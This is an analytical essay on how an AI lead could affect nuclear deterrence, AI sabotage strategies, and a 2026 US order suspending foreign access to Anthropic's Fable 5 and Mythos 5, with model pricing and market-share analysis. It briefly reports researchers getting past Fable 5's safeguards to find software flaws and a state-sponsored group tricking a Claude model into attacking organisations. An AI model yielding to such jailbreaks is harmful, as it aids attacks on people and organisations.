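Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. States get it by making some of their weapons very hard to destroy. The US spreads its weapons among underground silos, bombers and submarines, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks.

If both sides can retaliate, attacking first is suicidal. According to Winter-Levy, the outcome of a crisis then depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited influence over Russia on matters Moscow considers vital. The US and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea, yet they also have little power to compel it.

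Relations between nuclear powers are defence-dominant, which means that holding a position is much easier than overcoming it. Although neither side can block the other's missiles, a state needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate, so an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them.

Political scientists debated a more general version of this question in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some believed that states care mostly about relative gains, so they refuse a deal that helps a rival more than it helps them. Others believed that states care mostly about absolute gains and accept any deal that leaves them better off. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) argued that the answer depends on how much states would lose by going to war. When those losses are acceptable, relative gains matter because a rival that gains more now may use its extra strength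 to attack later. When the losses are too great for anyone to consider war, a rival's extra strength is less of a threat, and cooperation becomes easier.

Suppose two states each hold territory worth 50 points, and the winner of a war takes all 100. If the attacker would lose 20 points in the fighting, attacking is worthwhile once its chance of winning exceeds 70 percent. An AI lead that raised this chance from 50 to 75 percent would make war attractive. But if the attacker would lose cities worth 200 points to retaliation, even certain victory would leave it far worse off than peace. The lead could then make war attractive only by preventing these losses, which requires disarming the other side before it can retaliate.

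Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue in *Foreign Affairs* that even a large AI lead probably would not end nuclear deterrence. The leading country could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rival from ordering a launch, or shoot down any missiles the rival launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with each of these, but not enough to make an attack safe.

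### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but only at low frequencies, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. The submarines' navy has cheap ways to respond, such as jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also keep their submarines in home waters, where they can protect them. Modern War Institute adds that AI would also help hide submarines,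 for example by steering drones that imitate them.

Submarines have not always been safe, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, the US could never have destroyed every Soviet weapon at once. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

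Missiles on trucks are easier to see but keep moving. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, since the US already collects more images than its analysts can study. An attacker doesn't need an exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where a truck might be. That area is

area = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²

A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite saw it, or within a smaller area if it has to stay on roads. If AI halves the delay to 15 minutes, the area shrinks to a quarter, but driving twice as fast restores it to its old size. The owner can also build decoys or hang netting over roads, and none of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

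### Missile defence and command systems

A missile from Russia or China reaches the US in about 30 minutes, travelling through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the US has 44 interceptors against such missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If the shots were independent, firing four interceptors at a missile would stop it 96 percent of the time. At that rate, the US could target only 11 missiles and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all.

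More interceptors would help, but decoys are cheaper. Interceptors in orbit are also mostly over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile rises. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors. AI could improve the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys, but only with good data on the decoys, and rivals try to hide that data.

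The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a perfect missile shield might not protect the leader in AI from nuclear attack. A state that feared such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities in advance. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that supposedly has a range of thousands of miles.

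The state with better AI might instead cut off the people who give launch orders from their forces. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Others could be destroyed, and AI might find ways to hack the warning and communication systems. States guard against hacking with separate networks that use different software. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership.

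Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about hacking, and their interview predates Claude Mythos. Since then, two OpenAI models have broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network. Nuclear networks are harder targets, because many have no connection to the internet and an attacker can't study them freely. But a hack that only delayed a launch could still matter, by giving the attacker time to find more weapons.

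### The arithmetic of a first strike

If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all N weapons is p^N. If p is 0.99, that chance is about 37 percent for 100 weapons and 0.2 percent for 600, which is roughly the number of warheads China has. The table shows how the chance changes at higher values of p.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | None of 100 gets through | None of 600 gets through |
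|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 94% |

An attacker facing 600 weapons is almost certain to miss at least one if it has a 99 percent chance of stopping each, but at 99.9 percent it has better than even odds of stopping them all. Missile defence can supply the difference, since an attacker that destroys 99 percent of the weapons and intercepts 90 percent of the rest stops 99.9 percent overall.

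To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 600, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one. By the 3/n rule of thumb, it would take about 17,000 successful tests in a row to be confident of having reached that level. The attacker could not get this confidence, because no state can run even one realistic test against a rival's whole arsenal. The lack of realistic tests is one of Fearon's main reasons for doubting that AI could make such an attack reliable.

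The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails separately. But 20 missiles on one submarine are lost together, so a state with 600 warheads may have far fewer independent targets. Losing command would be worse, because it could stop every weapon from being launched. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30 percent chance of blocking all launch orders until the weapons have been destroyed. The chance of no retaliation then rises from 0.2 percent to about 30 percent, and building more weapons hardly lowers it. Different kinds of weapons, separate networks and sealed orders written in advance protect against these shared failures better than extra warheads do.

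Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If one new decoy fools the attacker's whole tracking system, hundreds of weapons might survive at once. The average success rate could still be 99 percent, but the one attack in a hundred that failed would leave the attacker facing the full arsenal.

Experts also disagree about whether a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Most academic theorists think even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would do unbearable damage. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who held that view and already expected a war might accept odds that would deter others.

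### The case that cheap manufacturing changes the balance

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument assumes that defenders will have time and cheap ways to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes both assumptions. He argues that cost, not physics, has kept a first strike out of reach. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large enough lead could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

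The leader would need a dense network of radar satellites to look for wakes and trucks, and laser satellites that can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. The leader would also need tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down the missiles that survived. More accurate guidance would allow much smaller warheads, which could cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks this would make political leaders more willing to order an attack.

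In his longer study, he considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Most submarines would be in port and most mobile launchers in their garages, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Submarine-launched missiles on low paths could hit inland targets within ten minutes. The attacker would lose much of this advantage if the defender raised its alert level, because launchers can disperse and submarines can leave port long before the attacker could build new weapons. The attacker would therefore have to keep months of preparation secret.

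Pimpale's cost argument is less convincing because his example assumes a larger price cut than he forecasts. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which makes defence uneconomic, and then supposes that the interceptor's price falls to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the two weapons equally expensive. The defender would still need several interceptors per missile, and more for decoys.

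Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take 21 or 22 percent. If AI made all of this free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the old total. To reach a tenth of the old cost, the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive partly because of the engineering in them. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses for navigation, costs over $100,000 but contains a few thousand dollars' worth of components. AI could therefore lower suppliers' costs too, though probably not quickly.

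*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more persuasive about the pace of response. It points out that the US began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. A follower that had to replace its submarines would be far too slow against a rival whose research had sped up tenfold. The follower's safety would depend on faster measures such as decoys, tunnels and more patrols.

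### What a leader could win without disarming its rival

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence holds, the loser of the AI race would keep its own territory but lose much of its influence abroad. Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. The US didn't threaten Russia with nuclear weapons to stop the invasion of Ukraine, and it probably couldn't credibly do so to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In such conflicts, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win, and AI might greatly improve those forces.

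*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats deterrence as a way to buy time. The country with better AI could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while its economy and weapons pulled ahead. The delay is more useful to a weaker state that has AI of its own. China could use the time to automate its industry and protect its weapons, so according to the essay, the US would probably fail to undermine China's deterrent. Russia has large forces but almost no AI industry, and might eventually fall so far behind that its government collapsed, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm.

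North Korea is evidence against the second part of this argument. Its economy has been far weaker than its rivals' for decades, yet neither its government nor its weapons programme has collapsed. The Soviet collapse also had many causes besides the arms race. Still, North Korea depends heavily on China, and no nuclear state has yet faced a rival whose lead kept growing for decades.

Trying to preserve deterrence could itself be dangerous. A state that feared for its weapons might let lower-ranking officers launch them, or build a system that launches automatically. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. It notes that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. A state could take these risks because it wrongly believed its rival was about to disarm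 it. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have no agreed rules to prevent this, even where they accept that a human should remain involved in launch decisions.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A lagging state could also deter its rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this, no state would try. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

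Sabotage can work just by delaying a project. If the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back by six, its lead shrinks to one month. Stealing the model would have much the same effect. But the rival has to make its threat early, because a leader with far better AI might be able to protect its data centres and threaten the rival's nuclear weapons.

MAIM works less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance. Wildeford and Delaney list the difficulties in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and no single one clearly justifies an attack. A rival might hide its data centres, or outsiders might not understand what its models could do. Sabotage could also fail, since the victim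 can rebuild or move the work elsewhere. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres risks a nuclear war, so the AI leader may not believe the threat.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had already criticised the idea in an essay with two RAND colleagues, also argues that the threat is not credible. Another objection is that sabotage may not deter anybody, because a state whose project is sabotaged loses no more than it would by giving the project up, so it might as well try.

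Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the point where AI systems take over AI research without human involvement is a clear enough line. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, leaving time to act. Vague lines can deter too. The US, for example, has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They also argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so it's better to discuss limits beforehand.

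That last point has some support from RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models US-China competition as a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The model shows that sabotage could happen, but it doesn't show that sabotage would keep the peace. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to both see and sabotage the other's work. If only one side can, the threat protects only that side. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

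### How large and how long the lead would have to be

An AI lead can overcome nuclear deterrence only if it is large enough to let the leader stop practically every weapon and lasts until the leader has built the means to do so. Pimpale estimates that building them would take two to five years once a country had a sufficient lead, and puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that gap stayed the same, then 17 to 53 months before the US finished building, China would have AI as good as the US had when it started.

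The rival also needs time to use its AI once it has caught up. Roughly,

lead needed = leader's building time − rival's response time

If building takes two to five years and the rival can respond in six months, the leader would need to stay ahead for 18 to 54 months. It would need a longer lead if the rival put out decoys and sent more submarines to sea before catching up. On these assumptions, today's lead is much too short.

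Much faster production would change the result. If the leader could build everything in one year and the rival still needed six months to respond, a six-month lead would be enough. Aschenbrenner expects something like this, and Amadori and colleagues quote his forecast that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could give the leader such an opportunity, though they think testing, military planning and political caution would still slow it down.

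A rival could see thousands of launches and new factories, and could respond or attack before the work was finished. It might not see a sudden improvement in how well AI analyses satellite images that the leader already collects. A hidden lead like this is more dangerous than its length suggests, but it only helps the leader find weapons. The leader would still have to destroy them all and risk its own cities on an untested system.

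### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations can't threaten to destroy an invader's cities, so in Powell's terms a stronger rival may be able to use force against them at an acceptable cost. A rival's better AI matters much sooner for these countries, because a lead of a few years in conventional weapons might be enough to defeat them, while disarming a nuclear power would require near-perfect success.

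Many states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. This protects them less than their own weapons would, because the ally would have to risk its own cities to defend theirs. If the ally lost the AI race, its conventional forces might no longer be able to help, and it would have to choose between doing nothing and making a nuclear threat that few would believe. Some states might then build their own nuclear weapons. Others could buy or copy much of the leader's technology. The Modern War Institute raises the case of South Korea, which already plans to hit North Korea's nuclear weapons with conventional missiles and might use AI to find the targets. A state without nuclear weapons could then threaten a nuclear state's deterrent.

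Winning a war also doesn't guarantee control of a country. Winter-Levy points out that the US had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars after many years. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has held off a much larger nuclear power with cheap drones and foreign help. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore make conquest slow and expensive if its people are willing to fight and it can keep getting weapons. It would lose much of that protection if the invader's AI could do the work of occupying troops and police.

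## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the cheaper alternatives

A country that leads in AI can pressure other countries, without fighting them, by denying them its best models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, and its customers had to rely on substitutes for almost three weeks.

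### The order and the return of access

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce requires licences for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts both models down for everyone |
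| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that even the NSA, which had been testing Mythos, lost access.

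Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, anybody could already download a model with the capability that alarmed the government. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same capability, in a letter that the Office of Rep.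 Liccardo (2026) published on June 18.

The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's parameters or code, which makes it hard to call this an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department itself had told cloud companies in three earlier opinions that remote access to software generally isn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

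The June 26 exemption restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

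To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

### What customers used instead

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, but some had already found it very useful. Politis reports that the payments company Stripe used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job its engineers expected to take more than two months.

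Most of the alternatives were also American. Developers went back to GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's older Opus models, which The Next Web considers a significant step down for programming. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes open-weight models from Canada's Cohere and from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) as alternatives that businesses could switch to immediately. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. According to The AI Daily Brief, it ranked behind Fable 5 but ahead of every Opus model in one public comparison of website code, although some companies' private tests put it behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

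凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes two American companies that moved work to Chinese models around this time. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on Claude than on its payroll. In June it switched to DeepSeek-V4, and it says this cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 percent, with the same success rate and slightly slower answers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers, moved routine work such as code review and document summaries off the leading models, and nearly halved its AI spending.

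Both companies wanted to save money, and neither is reported to have switched because of the order. There is also no sign in the usage figures that the order started the shift. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, Chinese models processed more text than American ones in each of the 28 weeks to November 8. That run began in the last week of April, more than six weeks before the order.

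Governments had fewer options. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). European politicians called for home-grown models, and many pointed to France's Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. In the short term, however, they tried to get the American models back. French President Macron discussed access through "trusted partners" with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

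### How much power the withdrawal gave the US

The strength of a threat to withhold a model depends on how much better that model is than the best substitute. Suppose a company gains $100,000 a day from the best model and $80,000 a day from the next best one it can get. Losing the best model for 19 days would cost it $380,000, plus the cost of switching. With no substitute, it would lose $1.9 million.

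The substitute also has to be out of the same government's reach. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A European company that used OpenAI as its backup for Anthropic would have been protected if Anthropic failed, but not from a decision by the US government.

The order clearly gave the government power over Anthropic, which accepted new obligations within three weeks. It's much less clear how much power the order gave the US over other countries. Macron asked for access, which shows that he valued it, but Washington doesn't appear to have demanded anything in return. The episode shows that the US can withhold a model quickly, but it doesn't show that other governments would make concessions to get one back.

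There is some evidence that they would. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the US. But that deal included American chips, which are harder to replace than a model.

Using this power also gives others a reason to escape it. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Satellite navigation is a good precedent. Because the US could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, so the US kept its leverage for many years. The US has less time with AI because the follower's models already exist.

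### Access to AI as part of national defence

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes the fullest argument that the withdrawal matters for security. Both researchers work at the University of Surrey, one on computer security and the other on AI. They start with a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked a Claude model into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that if attackers use such models, defenders will need comparable ones.

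But a foreign government can cut off defenders' access, as the US did in June. Attackers will keep theirs, because they can open ordinary accounts under false pretences or download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. A country could therefore be attacked with nearly the best AI while being denied it for defence.

Such a country can't realistically build its own frontier model. The US and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. A determined state can build an older model fairly cheaply, though Woodward and Rogoyski call such a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026.

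They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. No government can switch off a model that somebody has already downloaded, but running one requires expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, and a country would need to spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on data centres for its most sensitive work.

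Governments could also restrict the fallback. China could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and the US could restrict the use of Chinese ones, as American officials proposed after Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot denies the American accusation that it trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. Fable 5 had been available for about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publicly supported open-weight models, arguing that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers have. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because a download site can close as easily as a paid service.

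The weakest step in their argument is the claim that defenders need the best models. They accept that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unrepaired software, and that a poor country would get more protection by spending its money on fixing those. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, also doesn't need a frontier model. And when American companies use Mythos to repair widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries that can't use Mythos. Those countries do lose the chance to search their own software, such as a tax office's payment system, for flaws before somebody else does. This loss is real and grows with the gap between the best model and the one they have.

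### What the cheaper models cost and who uses them

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens, while the small Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 14 cents. It also reports that the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro had similar test results to GPT-5.5 at about a twelfth of the price.

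The cost of a finished job is a better measure than the price per token, because one model may need far more tokens than another for the same job. In an example from The AI Daily Brief, GLM-5.2 built a web page for 6 cents, and Opus 4.8 built a comparable one for 49 cents.

The best evidence on what businesses buy is a September 2026 survey of 400 American executives, commissioned by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Kimi alone took 61 percent, compared with 7 percent for Llama, the leading Western model.

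This sounds like a Chinese victory, but open models are a small part of the market by value. They processed 19 percent of the tokens, up from 11 percent a year earlier, and received only 4 percent of the money, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The difference comes from the price. Open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones 70 cents, so

open models' share of spending = (19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

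Spending on Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models rose from about $16.5 billion to $122.7 billion in a year. Cheaper competitors may have limited that growth, but they haven't turned the best models into niche products, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) suggested could happen.

The Chinese share is much higher on OpenRouter, where Chinese models processed 116 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (55 percent) in the first full week of November. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around, since a company that only wants Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. About 80 percent of the tokens come from AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use far more text than a person would. A model with a high token count therefore does a lot of work, but that work may not be worth much.

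### Why the best model is worth more on hard work

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, asked after the withdrawal whether Europe should pay for an all-out race to close a gap of a few percentage points. Her doubt is reasonable for most everyday uses, but a small gap in general capability can make a large difference to the results on difficult tasks.

The clearest example is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the projects, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded on about 21 percent. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were only five points apart on Epoch AI's general index.

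The S-shaped curve relating capability to success can explain both facts. Going from 21 to 41.3 percent multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. If the same five points have the same effect on the odds in easier work, the stronger model succeeds 98 percent of the time on a task where the weaker model succeeds 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose a human would charge $600 for the hard project and $2 for the routine task, and the customer has to hire one whenever the AI fails. The table shows the most a customer would pay for one attempt by the best model, ignoring the time it takes to check the work.

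| | Hard project | Routine task |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's success rate | 41.3% | 98% |
| Second-best model's success rate | 21% | 95% |
| Highest price with no second-best model | $248 | $1.96 |
| Highest price if the second-best model is free | $122 | $0.06 |

A customer with hard projects should be willing to pay up to $122 more for the best model, even when the alternative is free. On the routine task, a model that costs 10 cents more isn't worth it. Similarly, Coinbase moved only its routine work to cheaper models. In December 2025, the investor Tunguz (2025) noted that even very large price differences shift only part of the demand, and that providers of closed models can still charge more for critical work.

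Running the weaker model several times helps less with freelance work such as design than with software. If the attempts were independent, three would produce at least one good result 51 percent of the time, but finding it can take a skilled person a long time.

Fable 5.2's lead on hard work may not last long, though, since OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it in general capability. The weaker models are also useful. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, the second-best models completed about eight times as many.

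### What the second-best model gives its users and its maker

An open-weight model gives users independence from its supplier. The order of June 12 would not have disrupted a company that was already running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own chips. Most companies rent chips, so they still depend on a provider, but they can move the same model to another one.

The second-best model also saves money for people who never use it, because it limits what the leader can charge for the best one. In the example above, it lowers that maximum by half on the hard project and by 97 percent on the routine task. The limit applies mostly to work that both models do well, and it didn't stop Anthropic from charging twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

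The maker of the second-best model gains some influence over the developers who build on it. Cursor, an American company that sells AI programming tools, has based a product on a Chinese open-weight model. According to Menlo's survey, 10 percent of AI developers now give models extra training for their own purposes, up from 6 percent in 2025. That work ties them to the model they started from, and their next product will probably be easier to build on the same company's next model. But Moonshot can't cut off a customer who already has Kimi's weights, so it has much less power over its users than Anthropic has over Claude's users.

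Moonshot doesn't receive most of the money American companies pay to use Kimi, because it often goes to the American firm whose computers run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of start-up founders in which nearly half of the companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, mainly through American providers or on their own machines. A follower can give away a model that becomes very widely used and still not earn enough to pay for the next one.

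A weaker model also doesn't help a user whose rival has a better one for the same hard job. If two design agencies bid for the same contracts and only one has a model that can finish 41 percent of them unaided, the other can't make up the difference with cheap tokens for routine work. A ministry has the same problem if its attackers have a better model for finding flaws.

Having an open-weight model gives a country no say over later models. If Chinese companies withheld their next models, as Anthropic reports some have begun to do with their best ones, foreign users would still have the models they had downloaded. These would work as well as before on routine tasks but would fall further behind on hard ones with every new release.

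## ChatGPT's head start and whether being first lasts

A company can keep its advantage after its model stops being the best. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for almost four months it had no well-known rival built on another company's model. Google then launched its own chatbot, Bard, which it later renamed Gemini. Since then, other companies' models have often been the most capable, but ChatGPT still has more regular users than any other AI assistant.

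### How many people use ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion for September 2026. At least nine in ten of those 1.2 billion users were therefore not weekly users in 2023, and most of them probably started when other chatbots were already available.

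Gemini's app grew from 650 million monthly users to over 1 billion in the year to autumn 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which counts weekly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in the weekly figure only about one week in four. If 400 million of Gemini's billion users opened it every week and the other 600 million once a month, Gemini would have about 550 million weekly users. OpenAI's total also includes other products, such as its programming tool Codex, though CTV News reports that ChatGPT accounts for most of it.

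By these counts, Google is hardly catching up. Gemini's users increased by 54 percent in a year and OpenAI's by about 50 percent, although OpenAI's earlier figure covered ChatGPT alone. Market share estimates suggest a faster change. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites data from the research company Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in early 2026.

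The table adds figures from Comscore, which measures internet use, and from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants.

| Measure (US only, 2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts, January (Comscore) | 70% | 17% |
| Share of prompts, June (Comscore) | 50% | 30% |
| Visitors on desktop computers, March (Comscore) | 33.9 million | 10.7 million |
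| Used in the past month, June (Zou) | 86% | 77% |
| Main assistant, June (Zou) | 58% | 25% |

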